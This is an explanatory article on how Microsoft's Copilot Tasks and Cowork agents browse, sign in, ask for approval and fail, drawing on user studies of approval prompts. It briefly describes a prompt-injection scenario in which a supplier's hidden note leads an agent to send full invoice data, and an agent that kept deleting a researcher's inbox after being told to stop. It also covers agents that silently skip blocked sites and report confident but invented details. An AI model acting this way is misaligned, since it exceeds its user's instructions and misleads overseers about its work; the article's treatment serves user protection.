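### Connectors, websites and files

Copilot can carry out each step by sending a request through a connector, operating a website in its browser, or creating or editing a file. The plumber job mostly needs the browser, plus a file for the spreadsheet. A connector would be useful if the user also asked who repaired the heater last time, since the invoice is probably in their email.

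Microsoft's page about connectors lists only OneDrive, Outlook.com, Google Drive, Gmail, and Google's calendar and contacts. To add one, the user selects it in Copilot, then goes to Microsoft or Google to choose an account and authorise access to particular data. Anyone who signs in to Copilot with a Microsoft account must use that same account for OneDrive and Outlook.com, so Copilot can't reach a second Outlook.com mailbox.

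Where a connector exists, it is usually the better choice because the service sends back the email or appointment as data, so Copilot doesn't have to find it on a screen. A connector also gives Copilot no more access than the user's own account has. But no connector covers local plumbers, hotels, landlords or car dealers, so most of Microsoft's launch examples depend on the browser at some point.

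Microsoft doesn't explain how Copilot chooses between these methods. It has published more about Researcher with Computer Use, a version of the Researcher agent for work accounts that operates a virtual machine. *Introducing Researcher with Computer Use in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, posted by a Microsoft employee under the name gauravanand (2025), lists the agent's tools as a visual browser for pages that need clicking, a text browser for reading pages faster, and a terminal for running code. A text browser would be enough for most plumbers' websites, which mainly list a phone number and services, but it is unknown whether Tasks has one.

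### One screenshot at a time

When Copilot operates a page visually, it repeatedly takes a screenshot and then clicks, scrolls or types. Microsoft wrote that in Copilot Actions, each screenshot informed the next step. In Researcher, according to gauravanand, an "orchestration" service runs this cycle with the model, sends the model's commands to the virtual machine and returns a screenshot of the result. Tasks very likely works similarly, because it uses the same kind of input to choose the same kinds of action.

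On the first plumber's website, the cycle might go like this:

1. The agent opens the home page and takes a screenshot. A cookie notice covers the bottom half.
2. The model interprets the image in light of the user's request and the steps so far. It identifies a "Reject all" button on the notice and a "Pricing" link in the menu.
3. The model chooses a single action, which is to click "Reject all".
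4. The browser carries out the click, and the agent takes another screenshot. If the notice has gone, the agent can open "Pricing". If it is still there, the click missed or the page is slow, and the agent has to try again or wait.

Finding one fee could take several more rounds. The agent might have to open the pricing page, scroll past the drain-cleaning prices and find the line "$89 call-out, waived if we do the repair". At ten rounds per plumber, checking all five takes fifty rounds. If each round had a 99% chance of going right and the agent never noticed its mistakes, it would complete all fifty without an error only about 60% of the time.

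Taking a new screenshot after every action improves those odds, because the agent can see that it has opened the wrong page and go back. It helps much less with mistakes of interpretation. If the model mistakes $89 for the price of the repair itself, the next screenshot still looks normal, and the wrong figure goes into the spreadsheet.

All these rounds also take time, though Microsoft says only that complex jobs take longer than simple ones. But the agent can reach information that appears only after someone clicks or fills something in. The results for Researcher suggest that this can help a lot. gauravanand reported that Researcher did 44% better with Computer Use than without it on BrowseComp, a test of finding facts scattered across the web, but only 6% better on GAIA, a broader test for AI assistants. These are relative gains, reported without the underlying scores. Computer Use also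 added a terminal as well as the visual browser, so the gains may not come from the browser alone.

Microsoft says that Copilot may need the user's approval to use certain categories of site, and that some may be off limits, but it doesn't list them. Copilot would also have to pause if the user had asked for quotes from plumbers, because quote forms usually ask for a name and phone number, which it needs approval to submit.

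Once Copilot has the figures, it makes the spreadsheet and, according to the launch post, "reports back when it's done". Microsoft doesn't describe a separate check of the finished work, such as reopening the five websites to compare the fees. The user therefore has to check it, and the links make that quick. Opening the pricing pages of the two cheapest plumbers would reveal the $89 mistake before the user calls anyone.

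### Why the agent arrives signed out

The computer that Tasks uses is very probably in the cloud, although neither Microsoft's launch post nor its support page says so explicitly. Microsoft wrote at launch that Tasks had "its own computer and browser". Reworked described a cloud-based browser environment separate from the user's machine, and the browser in Copilot Actions also ran in the cloud.

Running the job in the cloud leaves the user's device free. The person in Boise can use their own browser for something else while Copilot reads about water heaters. They can presumably close the laptop too. Microsoft doesn't promise this, but unattended scheduled tasks would make little sense if the laptop had to be open for every run.

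The drawback is that the agent isn't signed in to any websites when it starts. When someone signs in to a website, the site gives their browser a cookie, a small file that the browser sends back with each later request so that the site recognises the user. Those cookies are stored on the user's laptop or phone, not in the agent's browser, so websites treat the agent as signed out even if the user has just signed in on their own device.

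This doesn't matter for a plumber's public website, but the user may also want recommendations from a neighbourhood network that shows its posts only to members. Copilot has no connector for the network, so it may ask for a takeover, in which the user controls the agent's browser, signs in and hands it back.

Copilot takes no screenshots during a takeover, so it doesn't capture a password as the user types it, but a screenshot taken after the user hands back control may show anything still on the page. Passwords normally appear as dots, but an address or card number in a half-finished form is visible. It is safer to submit the form, or at least leave the page, before handing back control.

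A takeover won't always work, because some sites check the machine as well as the password. A commenter on gauravanand's post wanted Researcher to sign in to a work account, but the employer's policy blocked sign-ins from external devices. Consumer sites tend to be less strict, though they may send a code to the user's phone when a sign-in comes from an unfamiliar computer, and somebody has to be there to enter it.

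The user can let Copilot store certain cookies so that they don't have to sign in again for every job. Microsoft says it encrypts the cookies and keeps them for up to 30 days, and that the user can delete them or turn off the option in Copilot's privacy settings. This suits a weekly job better than a monthly one, because a cookie saved on 1 January may be gone by 1 February, 31 days later. Microsoft doesn't say whether using a cookie restarts the 30 days. A website can also end the session sooner, as banks often do after a few minutes.

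Microsoft says Copilot doesn't store passwords, card numbers, bank details or government ID numbers. But if a user allows stored cookies, a cookie from a signed-in session can open the account without the password. Encryption makes the cookie harder to steal, but Copilot can still use the session in a later job, which is the purpose of storing the cookie.

### Working in the user's own browser

Copilot Cowork avoids most of these problems with a browser feature that runs on the user's own device instead of in the cloud. When Cowork needs a website, it opens it in a hidden Edge tab that has the user's existing cookies and sign-ins. Microsoft says this gives the agent exactly the same access to websites as the user, and that the cookies and passwords stay on the device. The feature came with Cowork's general release in June 2026, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork launches worldwide*,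 and was still in preview in August.

The user follows the work in the chat, where short labels such as "Submitting form" mark each step. Cowork brings the hidden tab to the front only when it needs the user's help, for instance with a test to prove the visitor is human, a sign-in code, an expired session or a locked account. When the user has finished, Cowork continues.

However, the user's device has to stay on. If the user closes the tab, loses the network connection or lets the laptop go to sleep, Cowork pauses until the user returns and sends a message such as "continue". In *Copilot Cowork browser use*, Nopanen (2026) found that browser use didn't work in scheduled or background jobs, and put support for them at the top of a wish list. Nopanen had Cowork use the browser to build another agent in Microsoft's Agent Builder. This worked, but some repeat attempts failed, once because Cowork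 couldn't find the right data source on the page. Building the agent took less than 1,000 credits, or less than $10 at the price CRN Asia gave, and Nopanen thought it would be cheaper and faster to learn to use Agent Builder.

For the plumber search, Cowork's browser would already be signed in to the neighbourhood network. It would also be signed in to the user's bank, shops and email, so a confused or manipulated agent could do more damage. The cloud browser can reach only the accounts that the user has opened to it. Unlike Cowork's browser, it could also check the plumbers' prices at 3 a.m. with the laptop closed.

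But most people deciding between Tasks and Cowork can't make this choice. According to Microsoft's instructions, the Edge feature requires a work or school account, and an administrator must have turned it on. The support page for the personal version of Cowork mentions browser-based tasks but not whose browser they use. For consumers who want an agent in their own Edge browser, Microsoft has begun rolling out Browse with Copilot to Premium subscribers in the United States. It works in a visible tab marked with a cursor icon.

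Other Microsoft agents also use a cloud computer, but their sign-in methods vary. Researcher, like Tasks, lets the user take over to sign in, and Microsoft says it discards the virtual computer when the session ends. Copilot Studio, which organisations use to build their own agents, has a hosted browser and can store sign-in details for the sites an agent needs. Builders can also list the websites an agent may use, and Microsoft stops the run if the agent tries to leave them. Microsoft describes no such list for Tasks. The Boise user could write "use only these three sites", but that would only instruct the model, not block other sites.

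| Agent | Where the browser runs | How it gets into accounts | What happens to the sign-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Tasks | Cloud | Takeover | Copilot keeps cookies for up to 30 days if the user agrees |
| Copilot Actions | Cloud, in a copy of Edge | Takeover | Not disclosed |
| Researcher with Computer Use | Cloud, in a temporary virtual machine | Takeover | Microsoft discards it with the machine |
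| Copilot Studio | Cloud or the organisation's own machine | Stored sign-in details | The details remain available for later runs |
| Cowork for work accounts | Hidden tab in the user's Edge | Existing sign-ins | It stays on the user's device |

### Watching and stopping a task

The user follows a job in the Tasks view. Microsoft says this view shows the steps Copilot is taking and any websites or actions involved, and that progress updates or intermediate results may also appear. The Boise user might see a search, then the names of five plumbers' websites, then a partly filled spreadsheet. Microsoft is less definite about whether users can watch the browser itself, saying only that they "may be able to observe" a task as it runs.

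An unfamiliar site in the list isn't necessarily a problem, since many sites carry reviews of plumbers. A visit to a shop or a webmail page would be harder to explain. It might be an ordinary mistake or a sign of prompt injection, and in either case Microsoft advises stopping the task and reviewing it.

The user can stop a running task by clicking the "interrupt message" button. The Tasks view also has controls to pause, stop or delete tasks and to edit schedules. Users can turn off scheduled tasks as well as pause them, but Microsoft doesn't explain the difference. It also doesn't say whether a regular task resumes from the same place after a pause. Cowork does resume from the same place, and it lets the user choose whether to pause immediately or after the current step finishes.

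Stopping a task doesn't undo what it has already done. This hardly matters for the plumber search, because the agent has only been reading. If the user had allowed the agent to request quotes and stopped it after the third form, three plumbers would already have the user's phone number.

### What a run leaves behind

After the search ends, more than the spreadsheet remains. The periods in the table come from the Tasks support page, except the 18-month period, which is the general rule in Microsoft's privacy FAQ for consumer Copilot.

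| What remains | How long | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and Copilot's replies | 18 months by default, if the general rule applies | Delete the conversation |
| Screenshots of web pages | "A limited time" | No control described |
| Task logs and outputs | "Limited periods" | No control described for the logs |
| Sign-in cookies | Up to 30 days, only if allowed | Delete them or turn off storage |
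| Memories for later tasks | No period given | Delete them or turn off memory |
| Access through connectors | No end date given | Unlink the connector |

The entries on screenshots and logs are the vaguest, though these records may contain the most information. A screenshot from the neighbourhood network, for example, could include the names and complaints of people who have never used Copilot. In 2025, Microsoft said it kept screenshots from Copilot Actions for up to 30 days and deleted them earlier if the user deleted the conversation. It has made neither commitment for Tasks, so someone who deletes a task can't be sure that its screenshots are deleted too. Only work in the browser produces screenshots, so a job that uses only connectors and files leaves none.

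Task memory can include preferences or important dates. After the plumber search, Copilot might store that the user lives in Boise and prefers firms that open on Saturdays. The user could then have less to type next time, but a later search could cover the wrong city if the user has moved.

Microsoft says that Copilot keeps no separate copy of what it finds in a mailbox linked through a connector, but that replies containing the information stay in the conversation history. For example, if Copilot found last year's repair invoice in Gmail and quoted the $340 total, that figure would stay in the history even after the user unlinked Gmail. The user would have to delete the conversation to remove it.

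Microsoft says that some Tasks interactions go through both automated and human review, for safety and to improve the product. Its privacy FAQ says that users can't opt out of human review of their conversations, and that outside research organisations may help examine them.

Users have more control over the use of their data to train AI models. Microsoft says it doesn't train on screenshots from Tasks or on data from connected services. It may train on other Copilot activity unless the user opts out, which signed-in users can do in the privacy settings. It removes names, addresses and other identifying details before training. According to the FAQ, Microsoft also exempts users under 18 and everyone in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam.

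Opting out applies only to future conversations, and Microsoft says it may still use the conversations for general product improvement, security and advertising. If someone receives personalised ads and has left personalisation on in Copilot, their conversation history may influence those ads. Microsoft doesn't say whether a request to Tasks, such as one about a leaking water heater, counts as part of that history.

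Since the August merger, Microsoft has said that its privacy FAQ applies only to the older Copilot app, and it has published a separate page for the updated one. People who used the older app must sign in to the updated one by 31 December 2026 to keep their eligible chats and content. After that, Microsoft won't be able to move anything left in the older app. It hasn't said whether task history is eligible, so it would be safer for former testers to sign in before then and save any results they still need.

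### What Microsoft has not disclosed

Microsoft has never named the model that runs Tasks. In an August note on how the personal version of Copilot works, Microsoft (2026) says that it uses models from "Microsoft, OpenAI, and other model developers". The note covers Copilot as a whole, and the product it names for multi-step jobs is Cowork. In November, Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) named several of Cowork's models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Cowork can also divide a job among several models at once. These later statements don't show what Tasks was using in February, when neither of those two models was available.

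The operating system is also unknown. The machine could come from Windows 365 for Agents, a Microsoft service that Copilot Studio and Researcher both run on. *Windows 365 for Agents unlocks secured, scalable AI automation* (Elaine_You, 2025) describes cloud PCs for AI agents and mentions consumer products among the possible uses, but it came out three months before Tasks and doesn't mention it. Even if Tasks does use the service, the operating system might not be Windows, because the service also offers Linux and browser-only machines, and Researcher uses Linux.

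Microsoft hasn't said which country the machines are in. Companies that build agents on Windows 365 can keep data in a particular region, but Microsoft describes no such option for Tasks. Someone whose mailbox contains clients' personal information might need to know the country before connecting it.

The most important missing detail is how Tasks keeps one person's task from reaching another person's files or cookies. For Researcher, gauravanand explained that each conversation runs on its own temporary machine, isolated from the user's device and the company's internal network. A filter checks every outgoing connection for safety and relevance to the user's request. Microsoft has published nothing comparable about Tasks, which can't follow that design completely because its cookies may remain for 30 days after a run. Either the machine is kept between jobs, or Copilot stores the cookies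 elsewhere and loads them into a new machine each time. A new machine would be safer because a harmful file from one job wouldn't still be there for the next.

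## When it must stop and ask

At the launch in February 2026, Microsoft promised users "control of the final decision". It said it had designed Copilot Tasks to ask for consent before "meaningful actions", such as spending money or sending a message. It didn't define "meaningful", and Microsoft's examples don't cover actions like deleting a folder, which most people would want the agent to ask about first.

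The support page does cover that case. As of mid-August, it listed five categories of action for which Copilot asks for approval or hands control back to the user. The middle column gives Microsoft's examples, and the right column applies the categories to the jobs in the launch post.

| Category | Microsoft's examples | Where it would come up |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Completing a purchase, submitting a payment | Paying a deposit on a party venue |
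| Personal information sent to outside websites | Names, addresses, phone numbers | Filling in a plumber's quote form |
| Actions involving other people | Sending emails or messages | Writing to a car dealer |
| Account changes | Deleting files, modifying cloud storage, cancelling subscriptions, changing settings | Cancelling an unused subscription |
| Sensitive submissions | Health-related submissions, government documents, security-related changes | None of the launch examples |

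These categories are broader than they may seem. Booking a plumber may not involve an upfront payment, but the form still requires personal information. The same goes for most apartment viewings and test drives. A pizza order falls into at least two categories, since clicking "Place order" both pays the restaurant and sends it the customer's address, though Copilot presumably asks only once.

Reading isn't on the list, so once the user has linked a mailbox, Copilot can apparently search it during a task without asking each time. Creating a document and blocking out study time in the user's own calendar aren't on the list either. But Microsoft introduces the list with "these include", so Copilot may also ask in other cases.

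Copilot has to recognise that an action belongs in one of the categories before it can ask. This can be hard on a website, because a button marked "Continue" may open a new page on one site and charge a card on another. Microsoft hasn't explained how Copilot tells the two apart.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a similar program, which used a language model to sort AI agents' tools by their descriptions into categories such as spending, sending and deleting. Yan then simulated users who had banned one kind of action. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped, and it stopped 4% of those it should have let through. These rates can't be applied to Tasks, because the test set included deliberately ambiguous tools and no buttons on web pages. They do show how an agent can skip a required question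 without any attacker, because the software misjudged what an action does.

### Approving an action or completing it

For actions in the five categories, Microsoft says the user must "explicitly approve or complete the action" themselves. Copilot carries out the action if the user approves it. To complete it themselves, the user takes over the browser and presses the final button. Microsoft doesn't assign each category to one method, though some sites may require the user to take over.

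A user who approves a hotel booking may see only Copilot's description of it, while a user who completes the booking themselves sees the hotel's own checkout page, with the total, the cancellation terms and perhaps an insurance box that the site has already ticked.

That page can mislead a person too. *Dark patterns* are interface designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared how agents, people, and people working with agents responded to 16 types of dark pattern. The agents often failed to recognise the manipulation, and even when they did, they put finishing the task first. People gave in through habit and mental shortcuts. According to a later summary by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, human oversight helped avoid the traps but also narrowed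 people's attention and added to their mental load.

Both methods normally require someone to be there, which defeats the purpose of a job that runs at three in the morning.

### Approval at setup

Copilot may ask for the necessary approvals when someone creates a scheduled task, so that nobody has to be present for later runs.

This works well for Microsoft's example of a scheduled task, a weekly email about the company's share performance. The user knows the recipient, subject and day in advance, and only the figures change, so having to approve an email to oneself every week would waste time.

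The launch examples of automatic rebooking and unsubscribing are harder. Suppose the evening email routine finds eight promotional lists that the user never opens. If Copilot asked about each one, answering would be hardly less work than clicking "unsubscribe" eight times. Consenting in advance saves that work, but the user then agrees before knowing which lists Copilot will choose. The user can usually fix a mistaken unsubscription by signing up again, but a mistake in rebooking a hotel room may not be as easy to fix.

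On the same support page, Microsoft tells users to "always confirm details before completing a transaction", but this safety advice doesn't fit the arrangement very well. In an unattended purchase, the details don't exist yet when the user consents, so the user can confirm only a rule for choosing them.

Microsoft also doesn't say whether an approval given at setup covers one website or any website, whether it has a spending limit or an expiry date, or whether the user can withdraw it without deleting the task. A later run might need an action that the user never approved, such as sending a passport number to a hotel. The agent could then wait, skip that step or abandon the run.

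### A hotel room that gets cheaper

In a hypothetical example, a traveller has booked three nights at $180 a night, or $540 in total, and can cancel for $50. The rate then falls to $150 a night, or $450 in total. The new booking is $90 cheaper, so the traveller would save $40 after paying the cancellation fee.

Suppose the traveller had given the agent this rule: "Rebook only if I save at least $60 after all fees, for the same hotel, dates, room type and cancellation terms." At $150 a night, the agent should leave the booking alone. The rate would have to fall to about $143 before it could rebook.

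Suppose the traveller had written only "rebook when the price drops". The table compares the two instructions, assuming the terms stay the same and the agent takes each instruction literally.

| New rate per night | New total | Result after the $50 fee | "Save at least $60" | "When the price drops" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $170 | $510 | Loss of $20 | Keep the booking | Rebook |
| $150 | $450 | Saving of $40 | Keep the booking | Rebook |
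| $140 | $420 | Saving of $70 | Rebook | Rebook |

At $170, following the loose instruction loses the traveller money. A careful model might take the fee into account and not act, but the instruction doesn't require it to.

Several small drops would be worse than one. If the rate falls from $180 to $170, then to $160 and then to $150, and each new booking carries the same $50 fee, the agent would rebook three times. The traveller would pay $450 for the room and $150 in fees, $60 more in total than if the agent had done nothing. The loose instruction also doesn't mention the booking terms, so the agent could swap a refundable room for a non-refundable one.

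Microsoft doesn't document how precisely a user can set such conditions, or how Copilot enforces them. The traveller can type the $60 rule, but if only the model applies it, the model must find the fee in the cancellation terms, do the subtraction correctly and keep the rule in its context. A separate program that blocked any payment above a set amount would be more dependable, although it would also need the fee amount.

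Yan recounts a case in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and kept going when told to stop. The instruction was clear, but no other part of the system enforced it.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions. Twelve enforced the rules with ordinary code or by asking the user, so that compliance didn't depend on a model's judgment. They also tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked for approval of every action that its permissions covered, and they found no way to approve one in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser as Tasks does, they couldn't set permissions for the browser. Tasks, which they didn't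 test, appears to offer the advance approval that ChatGPT's chat lacked, because users give approvals at setup. But Microsoft hasn't published enough to show whether enforcing those approvals depends on a model's judgment.

### What Cowork shows before it acts

Microsoft has described Cowork's approval window in more detail. According to the Cowork support page, the window shows a preview of what Cowork plans to do, a Cancel button and a button labelled with the action, such as "Send", "Post" or "Create". "Send" is harder to press by mistake than "OK" because it names what will happen.

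The page, last updated in August 2026, lists the same five categories as the Tasks page in almost the same words. Unlike the Tasks page, it also says Cowork asks before writing files. Microsoft's *Application card* for the work version similarly says Cowork needs explicit approval before carrying out sensitive actions.

Microsoft tells Cowork users to check the recipients, content and other details before they approve. This is easy for an email, because the preview can be the email itself. A preview is less helpful for the hotel, because "Book three nights for $450" is accurate and looks like a bargain, but the traveller also needs to know the old total, the cancellation fee and the new terms.

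Cowork requests approval before it activates a schedule. That approval settles when the job will run, but Microsoft doesn't explain whether it also covers the job's actions, such as purchases, or whether Cowork requests separate approval for those.

### Whether people read the prompts

No published study appears to have tested the approvals in Copilot Tasks. The evidence comes from other agents, several of them made for programmers, and most of it is discouraging.

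Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding exercise. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

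The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to pay attention than someone whose own card is about to be charged. Anthropic also used the results to justify one of its features, an automated check that replaces most of the prompts and blocked 89% of the same commands. But the testers' incentives don't easily explain the decline over a session, since they were the same at the start as at the end. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue."

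Other evidence points the same way. In a survey of 16 agent users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. (Some reports belong in both groups.)

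Showing people more information can at least partly fix the second problem. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a prompt that reads only "Allow this action?" leaves the user more or less guessing. Hossain and colleagues tested how much difference better prompts make.

In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks fine because the user has approved this recipient and the file has an ordinary name. To see the problem, the user has to know what the agent did several steps earlier.

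Eighty volunteers, 20 for each type of prompt, judged 12 requests each. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
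| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The best prompt more than halved the unsafe approvals, but it doubled the time people needed and led them to reject a few more legitimate requests. Most of the benefit came from adding information. The further gain from rearranging it, which is the difference between the last two rows, could be due to chance. Participants knew they were there to judge requests and saw far more bad ones than a normal user should, so they were probably more alert than someone approving a dinner order.

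Based on Microsoft's description, Cowork's preview seems closest to the second row, because it shows the action but not necessarily how the agent arrived at it. In that row, people still approved more than two in five unsafe requests.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 303 people did realistic jobs with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. When the only warning was a notice at the start, 8.6% of people noticed anything odd, compared with 25.0% when an alert interrupted them at the suspicious moment. The study tested warnings rather than requests for approval, but in both cases the user must decide whether to trust what the agent has just produced.

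The alert helped much more with some tasks than with others. In a web search task, it raised the share of people who noticed from 9.8% to 50%. In a travel task, where the agent inflated a competitor's price to favour one seller, the share rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. A person can open a search result in a few seconds, but comparing itineraries means redoing much of the agent's work. The hotel job is hard to check for the same reason if the user can't easily see the other prices.

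Microsoft's own researchers have also found that an agent can ask for approval before irreversible actions and still make guesses that users miss. In Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues' *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, a web agent that asks for such approval. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price it couldn't find, and only three of those participants noticed.

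An approval prompt might not have caught this, because estimating a price isn't a consequential action. If the agent had then tried to buy the passes, the prompt would have come after the mistake, and might have shown a correct price for a purchase that made no sense. In a later study by the same team, also with 12 people, a new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

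### Fewer questions, or better-timed ones

Anthropic concludes from its data that an agent should ask less often. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. People seem to push back when the question is rare and concerns the whole job. In October 2026, Anthropic said it would extend its automated check to most Claude apps as the default.

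An independent study supports asking about plans. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites in four ways. Plan-based supervision was associated with fewer problematic actions. It helped less once such an action had appeared on the screen, when people still often failed to step in successfully.

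The case for asking more often is that it can reduce wasted work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) note that many agents let the user check the result only at the end, when one early mistake may have spoiled everything after it. They developed a model that places checks during the job by weighing the time each check takes against the time the user would lose by redoing the work. In a test with 48 people, this made tasks 13.54% faster on average than checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The study doesn't support asking at every step, though, and one participant in an earlier part of it would rather have done the whole job themselves than check each of the agent's steps.

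These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of questions. Anthropic counted requests for permission, which come up dozens of times a day in programming. Zhou and colleagues added a few checks on whether the work was still on course. The five categories in Tasks are all requests for permission. Copilot doesn't need permission to click, scroll or read, so it should ask much less often than a programming agent, and its users may be less tired of the questions. But a search for the wrong weekend doesn't fall into any of the categories, so the user might not notice the mistake until Copilot asks for approval to pay. Users can include an earlier check in their request, such as "show me the shortlist before you contact anyone".

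The closest evidence on approval at setup comes from Yan's study of 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. In another, a model let some actions through and asked about the rest. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

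Most of the people with rules avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and "allow" for only 10 of the 140. When the agent did ask, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that judged every action. For the lounge pass, the figures were 61% and 32%. Overall, the people with rules blocked a smaller share of unrequested actions than the other group, by about 20 percentage points, yet they felt just as much in control.

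Yan can't explain why participants approved more. They saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask", so the approval rates aren't directly comparable, and nobody was spending real money. The rules were also much broader than an approval at setup, which covers only one job. A traveller may be happy to approve "rebook this hotel if I save $60" but not "spend money". Still, if Tasks users are as reluctant to commit themselves as Yan's participants were, many scheduled tasks will stop and wait for an answer.

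The traveller can let the hotel search run unattended without consenting to the purchase in advance. They can schedule the price check and add: "If you find a rate that meets my rule, don't rebook. Email me the old total, the new total, the cancellation fee, the terms and a link." The email goes only to the traveller, so it is easy to approve at setup, and it contains the figures needed to judge the offer. The rate may be gone by the time they read it. At $140 a night, they would then miss a $70 saving, while a wrong booking that they can't cancel could cost the full $420.

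## How it goes wrong and how to notice

When a traveller asks only for an email about hotel prices, the email may contain the wrong price or never arrive, but the traveller can't lose $420 on a bad booking. Microsoft warns that Copilot may misinterpret instructions, make mistakes or follow hidden instructions, and it tells users to monitor results closely. It hasn't published how often this happens, and nobody else appears to have published an evaluation of Copilot Tasks. The available evidence comes from Microsoft's warnings, users' complaints and tests of other agents.

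### A misunderstood request

Suppose someone writes "cancel the gym on Saturday", meaning a spin class. Copilot could read this as a request to end their gym membership that day. Both readings are reasonable, and the request doesn't specify which is right.

This kind of mistake often shows up within the first few steps. In the Tasks view, the user would see Copilot open the membership page when they expected the class timetable. Copilot also needs the user's approval to end a membership, so they should get another chance to catch the mistake. They can stop the task and write a fuller request, such as "Cancel my 10 a.m. spin class this Saturday. Don't change my membership."

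Misunderstandings are harder to spot in documents, because a study plan can look polished and still follow last year's syllabus. It helps to reread the original request, then check the dates, names and source files against it. Microsoft tells Cowork users to treat documents and messages as drafts, and to review any form Cowork fills in before submitting it.

### An error midway through a long job

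Copilot can also go wrong after understanding the request. Milan Parikh, the data architect Barry interviewed, described jobs that appear to succeed but have failed because a checkout page changed or the agent skipped a confirmation step. Parikh considered detecting such errors a bigger problem than carrying out the task, and said most current systems can't detect them well.

The usual sign of a mistake is a missing record, such as the confirmation email that normally follows a restaurant booking or the card charge that follows a purchase. It is safer to look for these outside Copilot's report, because the system that made the mistake also wrote the report. In its August note on Copilot, Microsoft warns that the assistant can make up content that sounds reasonable, so a booking number in the report is weaker evidence than an email from the restaurant.

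Long jobs are more likely to go wrong because each step adds a chance of error. If each step has the same chance *p* of going right, a job of *n* steps has a *pⁿ* chance of finishing without an error. This assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another.

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
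| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right would complete a 20-step job without an error only about one time in three.

Agents that catch and fix their mistakes do better than this, because an error spoils the job only if it isn't fixed. Suppose an agent gets 5% of its steps wrong but catches and fixes four out of every five errors. Only 1% of steps then end in a lasting error, and the success rate for 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Catching an error afterwards doesn't help when the action can't be undone, such as sending an email.

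Real errors aren't fully independent either. If Copilot misreads a date at the third step, it may carry out the next 17 steps correctly and still book the wrong weekend. Dominik Tomicevic, a software executive whom Barry also interviewed, said small errors can "quietly snowball into big mistakes" when an agent reruns a job while websites and inboxes change.

### A site that keeps the agent out

The clearest sign that a website is blocking automated visitors or requires a login is a request for the user to take over the browser. The user can then log in or complete the step by hand.

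A block is harder to notice when Copilot works around it. If one of three rental sites refuses to load, Copilot might return a complete-looking list from the other two. Asking for the number of results from each site shows which one is missing.

Telling Copilot to find a way past the block would break Microsoft's rules for Tasks, which forbid attempts to get around another company's security features or restrictions. Many listing sites will email new matches to their users, and Copilot can read those emails through a connector without opening the site.

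Blocks cause more trouble when nobody is there to take over, and in August Nopanen was still advising against unattended work with Cowork's browser. A scheduled task in Copilot Tasks could run well for weeks until a sign-in screen blocks it. For example, if the user lets Copilot store a sign-in cookie and using the cookie doesn't extend its 30-day life, a weekly task could sign in 7, 14, 21 and 28 days later, but not after 35.

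### A scheduled run that fails unnoticed

If a weekly job works 98% of the time and its failures are independent, the chance of a year without a failure is 0.98⁵², or about 35%. On average, about one run a year will fail. That may be fine if the failure is a missed share-price summary, but not if it happens in the week a tax bill is due.

Failures that cluster produce a different pattern. If a website redesign breaks the job in March, every later run may fail too. The 98% average could even come from 49 people whose job always works and one whose job never does. More people would then have a year without failures, but the fiftieth would get nothing from the job and might take months to notice.

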